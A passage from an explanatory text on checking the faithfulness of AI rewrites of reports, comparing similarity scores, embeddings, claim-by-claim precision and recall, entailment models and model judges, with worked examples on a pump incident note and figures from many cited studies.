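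Over four drafts, the agents also undid earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent made 90 percent of the requested corrections in its second draft, but by the fourth draft only 66 percent of all the corrections requested so far were still in place, even though the earlier feedback was in its input the whole time. Keeping the history in the chat lets a model restore what it dropped but doesn't ensure that it will.

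Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on a smaller set of 75 questions. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan cut the break rate after one correction from 29.6 to 16.1 percent for OpenAI's agent. Handing the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions cut it to 10.7 percent. Neither remedy helped much with format requests, and the separate model left OpenAI's citations even worse after a correction.

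The agents also did less damage to the document when one message contained several corrections. This suggests sending corrections together, which also means fewer passes. A user can shorten the chain of rewrites further by making each new version from the original source instead of the latest rewrite, so that the safety officer's version doesn't inherit errors from the supervisor's version. But starting from the source also discards any corrections people made along the way. If the supervisor had found out that the pump was really P-3, the user would have to include that in the next request along with the operator's note.

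## Measuring change with similarity scores

A hospital that rewrites thousands of notes a week can't have someone check every rewrite against its source. A program can instead give each pair a *similarity score*, a single number for how alike the two texts are. These scores are fast to compute and repeatable, but they mainly reflect how much the wording changed. A rewrite can score high even if deleting one word reversed the report's main finding, or score low because the whole report was reworded, even if every claim stayed the same.

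### Scores computed from words

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The character error rate used on the rocket reports is based on it. Edit distance can count edits to characters or words, and dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the share that changed.

*Word overlap* is the share of words that two texts have in common. ROUGE and BLEU, the best-known scores of this kind, also count shared phrases. They are popular because they require no medical knowledge or special model. However, *RadEval* (2025), which describes a toolkit for scoring radiology text, warns that they underrate reports that give the same clinical meaning in different words.

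*Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares how often each word occurs and ignores word order. If P and Q are the word frequencies of the two texts and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all words, with p and m the frequencies of a word in P and M. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common.

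Suppose the source sentence is "no leak was seen from the walkway". One rewrite, "a leak was seen from the walkway", is false, while another, "nobody on the walkway noticed any leakage", is faithful. All three sentences have seven words.

| Measure | False rewrite | Faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the source | 6 of 7 (0.86) | 2 of 7 (0.29) |
| Two-word phrases shared | 5 of 6 (0.83) | 1 of 6 (0.17) |
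| Edit distance in words | 1 of 7 (0.14) | 7 of 7 (1.00) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Every measure puts the false sentence closer to the source. This happens beyond this example because reversing a statement usually takes one word, while restating it replaces most of its words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared short instructions with reversed and reworded versions by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. The reversals averaged about 0.72 and the full restatements about 0.06. By the same measure, the false leak sentence scores 0.75 and the reworded one 0.17.

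Scores that ignore word order can also miss changes in meaning. "The pump tripped before the seal failed" and "the seal failed before the pump tripped" contain the same words, so their divergence is 0 and their word overlap is perfect. Yet an investigator would draw opposite conclusions from them about what caused the trip.

### What embeddings repair

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, like the lists Abdulhai and colleagues used to measure how far models had moved student essays. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists, u and v, by the angle between them:

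cosine = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in u. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what any single number represents.

Embeddings largely solve the problem of synonyms. A model can learn that "noticed" and "seen" are close in meaning, so a faithful restatement no longer has to score near zero. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six widely used embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86.

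### What embeddings still miss

Opposites occur in similar contexts too, so embeddings tend to place them close together. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) report that a common embedding model scored "Global warming is real" 0.81 against "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 against a sentence saying there was no doubt that global warming is real. Training on negated and hedged sentences changed the scores to 0.39 for the hoax sentence and 0.85 for the other, and slightly reduced general performance. The weakness is therefore not inherent in embeddings, but a popular model will probably have it.

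In longer sentences, a negation lowers the similarity score even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

Frias also audited a working safety check that compared rewritten instructions with their originals and was meant to flag any with a cosine below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. These 56 rewrites scored from 0.83 to almost 1, and 15 faithful ones scored from 0.87 to 0.99, so no threshold could have separated the two groups well. The check did worst on changed quantities and on obligations weakened from "must" to "should", the changes that matter most in a report full of doses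 and instructions.

Some embedding models did much better in a fairer test, in which Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. The two best models ranked the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But real rewrites are not matched in this way, and when Frias used one of those two models in the safety check, it did no better than chance on new texts. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because they come from a single project's small test sets, with ten pairs per condition.

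Embedding models are also poor at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on matching financial questions with one of two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", a 20 percent stake is right and a 5 percent stake is wrong. Average accuracy was 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, and accuracy on four-digit numbers was at chance level.

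In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on weights, lengths, volumes and times, and found that similarity depended heavily on how a quantity was written. Two of the most downloaded models rated 2.5 kilograms as more similar to 7.5 kilograms than to 3, presumably because both decimals end in ".5". A rewrite that misreports 6.5 bar as 9.5 could therefore score higher than one that rounds it to 7.

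These tests used sentences or short phrases, and whole reports are harder. In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built an embedding model to capture details such as side, size and certainty in radiology reports. The model ranked artificial examples almost perfectly. They then planted one-sentence errors in real reports and checked whether each faulty report scored lower than a faithful paraphrase of the same original.

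| Method | X-ray reports, all errors | CT reports, all errors | X-ray reports, left and right swapped | CT reports, left and right swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of whole reports | 54% | 54% | 10% | 7% |
| Sentence-by-sentence comparison | 62% | 72% | 45% | 63% |
| GREEN, a language model that looks for clinical errors | 74% | 78% | 81% | 78% |

When a report had a swapped side, such as "left" for "right", its whole-report cosine similarity to the source was higher than that of an accurate paraphrase at least 90 percent of the time. Changing one word barely moves the embedding of a long report, while an accurate paraphrase moves it a lot. Comparing the reports sentence by sentence helps because the rest of the report can't dilute the error.

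### Twenty-three model versions compared

Simple counts of what a rewrite kept can supplement a cosine. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, October 2026) compared 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT with rewrites by 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The versions dated from June 2023 to August 2026. The main purpose was to test detectors of AI writing, but the researchers also checked all 91,953 usable rewrites on four measures.

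Besides cosine similarity and length ratio, they calculated what share of the source's numerals and what share of its capitalised terms, a proxy for names, reappeared in the rewrite. A program can do this with a few rules. It ignores repeats, capitalised terms shorter than three characters, and the first word of a sentence unless that word starts with at least two capitals, as "DNA" does.

| Measure | Lowest average for any version | Highest average for any version | Range of the versions' medians |
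|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.899 (GPT-5) | 0.946 (Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5) | 0.907–0.953 |
| Numerals kept | 0.748 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.904 (Muse-Glimmer) | 1 for every version |
| Capitalised terms kept | 0.704 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0.870 (Qwen2.5) | 0.750–1 |
| Length ratio | 0.901 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 1.361 (Qwen3.8) | 0.843–1.282 |

All 23 versions look faithful and much alike by cosine similarity alone, but the counts separate them more clearly. The numeral averages overstate how well the rewrites kept numbers, because an abstract with no numerals automatically scored 1, and about a third of the abstracts had none. Without those abstracts, the averages would be roughly 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for Muse-Glimmer. But some of the numerals counted as missing had only changed form. For example, the program counts 0.37 as lost if the rewrite has 37%.

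Newer models did not consistently stay closer to the source. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, kept the most capitalised terms, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept the fewest.

The losses are probably larger than in ordinary rewriting, because each model reduced the abstract to bullet points and then expanded those into a new abstract of at most 250 words without going back to the original. It therefore couldn't recover any number the bullet points left out.

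Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites, produced by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with their sources. They found missing method names, a finding about Eurasians narrowed to "Europeans and East Asians", a titration procedure that the source never mentioned, and a reported increase that had lost the qualifier "weakly". Nakajima and Mizuno did not count how often such changes occurred, but the examples come from versions whose average cosine similarity was about 0.9 or higher.

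The counts detect some losses in rewrites of the pump note but miss others. By these rules, the note contains five numerals (14, 10, 2, 6 and 25) and one capitalised term, P-2. The 47-word rewrite keeps all of them and scores 1 on both counts, although it drops the witness, turns a guess into a cause and removes "abt" from the pressure. Operator J doesn't count as a name because a single letter is too short. The 26-word version that left out the times and the pressure keeps only one of the five numerals, the 2 in P-2. Its numeral score of 0.2 reveals a loss that a length ratio of 1.0 would hide.

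### Length and similarity

A low cosine can also reflect a difference in length. *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 wrote a one- or two-sentence synopsis of each of 9,984 incident reports from a US aviation safety database. The researchers compared each synopsis with the safety analyst's own. The task was summarising rather than rewriting, but the scoring problem is the same.

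Longer human synopses tended to score higher with all three embedding models the researchers used. The correlation between length and score was 0.50 for BERT, 0.32 for SBERT and 0.25 for aeroBERT, a version of BERT adapted to aerospace text. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that length can account for in a straight-line fit, which is 25 percent for BERT and about 6 percent for aeroBERT.

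In the lowest-scoring pairs, the human synopsis is typically terse and the model's is much longer. One analyst wrote only that a light twin and a single-engine aircraft had a near mid-air collision at Isla Grande. BERT and SBERT both scored this pair among the least similar in the set, but aeroBERT gave it a score of 0.936.

Part of the link with length may be real, because a one-line synopsis leaves out details that a longer one includes. But the score can't distinguish a missing fact from a brief style. Length is a serious confounder for rewrites because models often expand short reports and condense long ones. A batch of short notes could score worse than a batch of medium-length ones even if the model rewrote both equally faithfully. Comparing reports of similar length, with similar ratios of rewrite length to source length, reduces the problem.

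The researchers preferred aeroBERT because its scores were the highest of the three models, which they took as a sign that it understood aerospace language better. But a model that gives high scores to every pair, including unrelated ones, would produce the same result.

### The need for a mismatched baseline

In *Using Large Language Models to Translate Machine Results to Human Results*, Niraula and Stubblefield (2025) used one program to mark abnormalities on chest X-rays and GPT-3.5 to draft reports from the marks. The cosine similarity between these drafts and the radiologists' reports averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.804 to 0.934. Niraula and Stubblefield described this as "strong agreement".

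Niraula and Stubblefield's own example gives reason to doubt that reading. The radiologist found fluid around the left lung, but the draft puts it on the right. They note the error and attribute it to how the system handled image orientation and position. If the example was among the scored pairs, it scored at least 0.804 despite the error.

To interpret 0.88, a reader needs to know what two reports about different patients would score. Chest X-ray reports share a layout, a vocabulary and many standard sentences about the heart and lungs, so even reports about different patients are alike. Unrelated texts also score higher with some embedding models than with others. In Tacheny's tests, pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one embedding model and 0.189 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent of the pairs with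 one model and 84.5 percent with another, while people rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

A researcher can easily calculate the baseline by shuffling the human reports, so that each draft is compared with a report on someone else, and averaging the cosines. If that average were 0.84, the drafts at 0.88 would have covered only a quarter of the distance from a report on someone else to an identical report, because (0.88 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.25. If it were 0.11, they would have covered 87 percent. Both baselines are hypothetical, and without the real one, readers can't tell from the published score how close the drafts are to the matching human reports.

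Nakajima and Mizuno calculated a baseline from random pairs of different abstracts. These averaged 0.109, so the rewrites clearly stayed on their sources' topics. But the abstracts came from every field of science, and a paper on migration is easy to tell from one on proteins. A baseline for incident reports should pair notes about the same kind of equipment, preferably of similar length.

Researchers who evaluate radiology reports have used other controls too. *RadRef* (2026) pairs reports with other patients' X-rays at random, then repeats the test with deliberately dissimilar X-rays, because a random one can happen to show similar findings. *RadMatch* (2026) scores the same "normal" report for every patient. Any credit this template earns comes from sounding like a typical report. On one large X-ray collection, three models beat the template by only 0.25 to 0.46 errors per report.

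Tacheny proposes converting each embedding model's cosine similarities to the scale of human ratings. This made one threshold usable across all six models. At a converted score of 0.8, people judged 79 to 86 percent of the accepted pairs to be similar, compared with 29 to 73 percent before conversion. But the conversion never reverses the order of two pairs, so a model that scores the false leak sentence above the faithful one will still do so afterwards.

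### A third of the text and 2.4 percent of the meaning

The scale matters just as much when a study reports change instead of similarity. In the New York study, Small and colleagues scored the residents' three-minute edits by normalised edit distance and by "semantic change", defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The edit distance was 31.5 percent for the model's hospital summaries and 44.8 percent for the physicians', but the semantic change was only 2.4 and 4.9 percent.

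The residents rewrote a third of the model's text, but the 2.4 percent change doesn't mean they left almost 98 percent of its meaning intact, because a cosine doesn't measure the percentage of meaning preserved. The embeddings came from BioClinicalBERT, a clinical relative of BERT, and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the cosine between random items in BERT approaches 1. If summaries of two unrelated patients scored 0.95, replacing one with the other would count as a 5 percent change, and 2.4 percent would be almost half of that. The 0.95 is another invented figure, because the real score for unrelated summaries can't be worked out from the 2.4 percent alone.

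Comparing the two groups is more informative because the same scale applies to both. The residents' edits changed the physicians' summaries about twice as much as they changed the model's. But the physicians' summaries varied far more in length, which may have affected the scores.

Edit distance, like the character error rate, does not measure changes in meaning. On average, the residents removed 396 characters from each of the model's summaries and added 197, but these counts do not show whether the removed text was a repeated sentence or the only mention of an allergy.

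### Screening batches and comparing models

The main advantage of similarity scores is speed. Prabhu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of reports in 8.8 seconds with their embedding model. GREEN took about 46 minutes on the same kind of processor, although a better-optimised version could narrow the gap.

Similarity scores are therefore useful for finding rewrites that have gone badly wrong. In a batch of 10,000 notes, a rewrite with a cosine near the mismatched baseline may belong to another patient or contain a refusal instead of a report. A rewrite that has lost most of its numerals, or is five times as long as its source, is also worth checking. Each measure detects different failures, so a reviewer should check the extremes of each one instead of averaging them into a single score. The reviewer also needs a random sample of rewrites with mid-range scores, because a rewrite with one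 reversed finding is likely to be among them.

Scores can also be used to compare models or prompts if the sources and the embedding model stay the same. Averages over thousands of rewrites can show that one version drops more numbers than another, as they did for Llama 4 Maverick and Muse-Glimmer. Word divergence is best suited to such large collections. Nakajima and Mizuno used it to measure how much the vocabularies of two model versions differed, and the difference largely predicted whether a detector trained on one version would recognise the other's rewrites. Word divergence did not measure whether either version was faithful to the source.

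No threshold on these scores can establish that an individual report is faithful to its source. A strict threshold would reject faithful rewording and still accept a report that says "administer" instead of "withhold". If a hospital reviewed only its lowest-scoring rewrites, it would usually select faithful paraphrases ahead of a report with left and right swapped, because the paraphrases would score lower.

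## Checking a rewrite claim by claim

In a claim-by-claim check, the checker judges each statement separately, so a single reversed finding can't be hidden by an overall score. This is slower than computing a similarity score, and the result depends on what the checker counts as one claim and how much a claim can change before it counts as lost.

### The procedure

The checker first splits both texts into claims, keeping each claim together with its qualifiers. For every claim in the rewrite, the checker looks for support in the source. For every claim in the source, the checker looks for a counterpart in the rewrite. Two formulas summarise the results:

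fact precision = claims in the rewrite that the source supports / all claims in the rewrite

fact recall = claims in the source that the rewrite keeps / all claims in the source

In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) applied this pair of measures to 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. They were testing how well models turn a note into a list of facts, so they compared each note with its list instead of with a rewrite.

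Each claim gets a label showing whether and how the rewrite changed it. A claim is *kept* if the two versions imply each other. It is *weakened* if the source's version implies the rewrite's but not the reverse, as when "tripped at 14:10" becomes "tripped during the shift". A *strengthened* claim goes beyond what the source supports, and a *contradicted* claim can't be true if the source is. An *omitted* claim appears only in the source, and an *added* claim appears only in the rewrite.

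| Label | Counts towards precision | Counts towards recall |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | Yes |
| Weakened | Yes | No |
| Strengthened | No | No |
| Contradicted | No | No |
| Omitted | Not in the rewrite | No |
| Added | No | Not in the source |

### Why both directions are necessary

A rewrite of the pump note that consisted only of "At 14:10, pump P-2 tripped" would have perfect precision, despite omitting everything else. Copying the whole note and adding ten invented sentences would give perfect recall.

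Measuring recall as well as precision can change how models compare. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested six models on explaining strategic decisions in Formula 1 races, using timing data that contained every relevant fact. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but its recall was only 0.46, meaning it stated 46 percent of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 0.82, and the highest recall, 0.84.

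Santillana combined the two measures with the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low. By this score, Claude came first and grok-4.3 last. But the order wasn't fixed, since grok-4.3 had the best F1 score in English. When the prompt asked for every supportable fact, average recall across five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

### The pump note scored

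By the definition of a claim used so far, the operator's note contains seven claims and the 47-word rewrite contains eight.

| Source | Rewrite | Label |
|---|---|---|
| P-2 tripped at 14:10 | P-2 tripped at 14:10 | Kept |
| Operator J thinks the seal was probably the cause | A seal failure was the cause | Strengthened |
| The pressure was about 6 bar | The pressure was 6 bar | Strengthened |
| No leak was visible from the walkway | There was no leak | Strengthened |
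| P-2 restarted at 14:25 | P-2 restarted at 14:25 | Kept |
| It ran OK | It ran normally | Kept |
| Check the bearing next shift? | The bearing needs a check next shift | Strengthened |
| (nothing) | The incident shows the importance of regular seal maintenance | Added |

Losing operator J also fits the first section's description of an omission. The table gives each claim only one label, and the strict score is the same with either label.

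*Strict scoring* accepts a claim only if it keeps the source's qualifiers. *Loose scoring* ignores qualifiers and accepts any claim on the same subject that doesn't contradict the source.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3/8 (0.38) | 3/7 (0.43) |
| Strict, with "ran normally" counted as strengthened | 2/8 (0.25) | 2/7 (0.29) |
| One-way implication | 3/8 (0.38) | 5/7 (0.71) |
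| Loose | 7/8 (0.88) | 7/7 (1.00) |

A plant that required at least 0.8 on both measures would accept this rewrite under loose scoring and reject it under strict scoring. A published precision or recall score therefore means little unless the researchers also say how they scored qualifiers.

The third row shows what can happen when a checker tests recall by asking only whether the rewrite implies each source claim. A pressure of 6 bar is also about 6 bar, and if there was no leak, nobody could have seen one from the walkway, so both source claims pass even though the rewrite strengthened them. The seal claim fails because a seal failure implies nothing about what J thinks. The operator's open question about the bearing also fails. This kind of recall test can miss raised certainty, which is another reason to run the precision test.

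As a compromise between strict and loose scoring, *TriQua* (2026) counts each basic fact as one unit and each qualifier as another. Its published score measures only precision, so it can miss a qualifier that the rewrite dropped. Recall, the share of the source's units that the rewrite keeps, accounts for these omissions. The pump note has seven basic facts and eight qualifiers: two times, "prob", operator J, "abt", the view from the walkway, "nxt shift" and the question mark. The rewrite keeps all seven facts but only three qualifiers, so its recall is 10/15, or 0.67.

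### Weighting by harm

All of these scores treat claims as equally important, as does *FActScore* (2023), an influential method for scoring long answers. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes weighting claims by importance.

A sensible way to weight a report's claims is by the harm each could do if it were wrong or missing. Suppose the plant gives three points each to the cause and the leak, because a fitter will act on them, two points to the bearing check, and one to each of the other four claims. Strict recall then falls from 3/7 to 3/12, or 0.25, because the rewrite kept only one-point claims. Other readers would need other weights, so the plant should set them for a known use.

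Even a weighted average can hide one dangerous error in a long report, such as GPT-4 suggesting a stroke in a patient with a migraine. A checker should therefore separately list every error above a chosen level of harm, whatever the total score.

### Entailment models

Checking by hand is practical for a seven-claim note but not for thousands of reports. An *entailment model* can automate the check. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis. Many also estimate the probability that the premise contradicts the hypothesis. For precision, the source is the premise and each claim in the rewrite is a hypothesis. For recall, the rewrite is the premise and each claim in the source is a hypothesis.

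*Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small entailment model to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trial record was the premise, and each sentence of the summary was a hypothesis. A summary's faithfulness score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. This score measures only precision. The program skipped sentences shorter than ten characters to remove fragments. That is reasonable for fluent summaries, but in a recall test on a clinical note the rule would discard "No fever".

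Automatic checks of this kind are only a few years old. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) traces entailment checks of summaries to FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022), and question-based checks to QAGS (2020) and QuestEval (2021). BARTScore (2021) instead measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary, given the source. *FActScore* then checked individual facts instead of sentences, but left recall for future work.

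Mujahid and colleagues tested whether six such checkers give steady scores when only the wording changes. They took 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers, and had GPT-4o edit each one in seven ways meant to preserve its factual accuracy. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, too long for most of the checkers, so for each summary sentence a program retrieved the most similar source passages, scored the sentence against each one and kept the highest score.

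The table shows average scores for the 351 summaries of court judgments under four of the seven edits.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Unrelated source sentence added | Rewritten with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
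| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing barely changed MiniCheck and UniEval scores but lowered AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores by more than a quarter. A hospital using AlignScore could therefore judge one model less faithful than another just because it rewords more.

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised five of the six averages. A copied sentence is normally supported, so adding one tends to raise precision. Padding can therefore improve a rewrite's score.

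All six checkers scored the negated versions lower, which Mujahid and colleagues interpret as a failure to recognise equivalent negations. But an entailment model they used to check the edits marked 54 to 68 percent of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5 percent for any other edit. In their published example, a sentence saying that neural solvers learn from observations became one saying that they "do not learn from observations". Edits like that reverse the meaning, so the checkers were right to score them lower. No human checked the edits, so the negation results are poor evidence about the checkers.

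The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. MiniCheck gave the original human-written summaries an average of 0.84 for court judgments and 0.32 for computer science papers. AlignScore's average for the same court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the program also retrieved the two sentences before and the two after each match. Short reports avoid the retrieval problem because the checker can take the whole source as input. These checkers date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

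### Asking the same questions of both texts

A question-based check takes questions and reference answers from the source. A program answers the questions using only the rewrite, and a judge compares its answers with the reference answers to find omissions. To find additions, the questions come from the rewrite and the program answers them from the source. For the pump note, "What does the incident show about maintenance?" has an answer in the rewrite but none in the source.

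The method finds only the changes that its questions cover. "When did the pump restart?" has the same answer in both texts. For "Was there a leak?", the answer is "no" in the rewrite and "none seen from the walkway" in the note, which a lenient judge might accept as a match. Someone has to ask "Where did the operator look from?" to reveal that the rewrite omits the walkway.

The most detailed recent example is *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It studied 37 tasks in which an AI agent repaired software and reported on its work to its user at four points. The agents drafted these reports from a record of their work, so the study measures what a report leaves out of that record rather than what a rewrite loses.

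A model extracted facts from the full record, such as failed attempts and remaining risks, and turned them into 4,799 usable questions. A second copy of the model answered each question three times from the reports and three times from the full record. A judge gave each answer full, half or no credit.

The answers scored 92.7 percent with the full record and 52.0 percent with the reports. On the final reports for the 30 tasks where the repair worked, the gap was still about 35 points. The study kept only questions that were at least partly answerable from the full record, which favours the record, but removing this filter would have changed the gap by less than one point. The model that generated the questions may also be biased toward technical detail. Among the questions that two models both rated relevant to a supervisor, the gap was 36 points.

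Two people then examined a sample of the facts that a reader couldn't recover from the reports. They estimated that 55 and 59 percent of the gap came from facts the reports mentioned without enough detail, and 42 and 34 percent from facts the reports left out. In one case, an agent had written two test scripts with different purposes, but its report mentioned a test without identifying the scripts or explaining what each did.

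A claim-by-claim check can make the same mistake if it accepts any mention as a match. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a fact to the reports, the answers did not improve. Adding the evidence behind the fact raised the scores by about 19 points over the bare mention. For the pump note, "The operator checked for leaks" mentions the inspection, but a fitter reading it can't learn what the operator saw or from where.

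The reports could be improved without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, their scores rose by about eight points.

### Model judges with a rubric

A *model judge* can do the whole check from written instructions. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the judge splits a text into claims, marks each one as supported or not, and reports the supported share. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used three labels for claims about hospital patients: supported, not supported, and not addressed by the record. The third label separates additions from errors, which a yes-or-no answer groups together.

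Chung and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to split the summaries into claims and judge each one. Its verdicts matched the labels clinicians settled on by majority vote and discussion up to 92.7 percent of the time. Individual clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5 percent of the time. But most of the claims were supported, so even a judge that rarely marked a claim as unsupported could agree with the labels often.

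*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this. It is the average of two rates: the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything therefore scores 50 percent. On LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of claims with human labels, *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a score of 77.6 percent for the open model Qwen3-32B. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the two best systems had both reached about 79.5 percent in November 2026. One of them is Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three models and is sold by their company.

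Their system accepted 81.9 percent of the supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of the unsupported ones, averaged over the benchmark's 11 datasets. If those rates applied to a rewrite with 40 claims, one of them unsupported, the system would wrongly flag about seven supported claims and have roughly a three-in-four chance of catching the unsupported one, so a person would still have to read every flagged claim.

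Long texts with one wrong detail are harder to check. One of the three models, working alone and judging each news summary as a whole, caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims, while the combined system caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of the improvement to reading the summaries one sentence at a time, which supports checking smaller units. But the strongest of the three models did nearly as well alone on a sample of these summaries, so splitting the text may help a good judge less.

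Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability, on 495 claims from the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8 percent and Jev's was 73.3 percent, but GPT-6 Astra approved 14 percent of the unsupported claims and Jev approved 23 percent. For a dose or an instruction, approving an unsupported claim is worse than questioning a supported one, so the rate of false approvals matters more than balanced accuracy.

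Some benchmarks are hard by design, such as *FaithBench* (2024), which collected summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed. The checkers available then were right about half the time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5 percent on the same benchmark. Most of these benchmarks test summaries and answers to questions, so a judge's accuracy on them does not show how well it would notice that a rewrite had dropped the word "about" from a shift note.

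### What a coarse scale hides

With a rubric, raters can also give a whole text a single rating, which is quick but hides the errors. In *AttacKG+*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite reports on cyber attacks to follow the phases of each attack. Three graduate students rated 15 of the rewrites sentence by sentence on a four-level scale.

Fourteen of the 15 rewrites reached the top level (more than 90 percent) for placing the text in the right phase. This rating does not measure whether the rewrites kept the content. The students rated consistency of meaning separately on the same four levels, and Zhang and colleagues describe a slight inconsistency with the original reports.

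The top level for meaning is "fully consistent with the original text", but it starts just above 90 percent, so a 50-sentence rewrite with four wrong sentences would qualify. The next level, "largely consistent", runs from just above 60 percent to 90 percent, so it would cover a rewrite of the same length with anywhere from five to 19 wrong sentences. The scale also treats a wrong server address and a clumsy phrase alike if each affects one sentence.

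On the same bands, the pump note's rewrite would be rated "largely consistent" by loose precision but only partially consistent by strict precision. The plant could use a list of the rewrite's claims and their labels to see which four claims to correct and which one to delete.

### Hard cases

*CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good split. Each claim should contain one checkable statement, the claims together should cover the original sentence, every name should appear in at least one claim, and no two claims should repeat each other. Splitting a sentence too finely can change its meaning. For example, if "Op J thinks prob seal" is split into "J has an opinion" and "the seal failed", the second claim loses the doubt and misstates the note.

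Splitting can also change the score of an unchanged text. If a checker divides "At 14:10, pump P-2 tripped" into "there is a pump P-2", "it tripped" and "this happened at 14:10", the rewrite's strict precision rises from 3/8 to 5/10. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that different splitting methods gave the same biographies different scores. It recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that splitting errors don't count against the text.

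The choice of unit also affects the results of pass-or-fail rules. *Averaging Bias* (2026) splits summary sentences into about five claims each, and its strict rule counts a sentence as faithful only if the source supports all of them. If each claim independently had a 95 percent chance of being supported, only about 77 percent of five-claim sentences would pass.

Models split ordinary prose into claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one factual error and three missing claims. Clinical notes are much harder to split. Munnangi and colleagues found that some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Experts reviewed GPT-4o's fact lists for 20 notes and judged only one list complete. A claim missing from the list never gets checked, so fact recall can look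 better than it is. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) recommends splitting one sentence at a time, because models that split a whole text at once tend to lose or invent content.

When the source is rough notes, the author's own sentences don't work as claims. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8 percent of the sentences in human-written summaries could not be checked because they were fragments, instructions or questions. Having a model rephrase the sentences as simple claims cut this to 0.4 percent. But a model that turns "Ck bearing nxt shift?" into a plain statement has already made the change the check is supposed to find. A better claim is "The author asks whether to check the bearing next shift".

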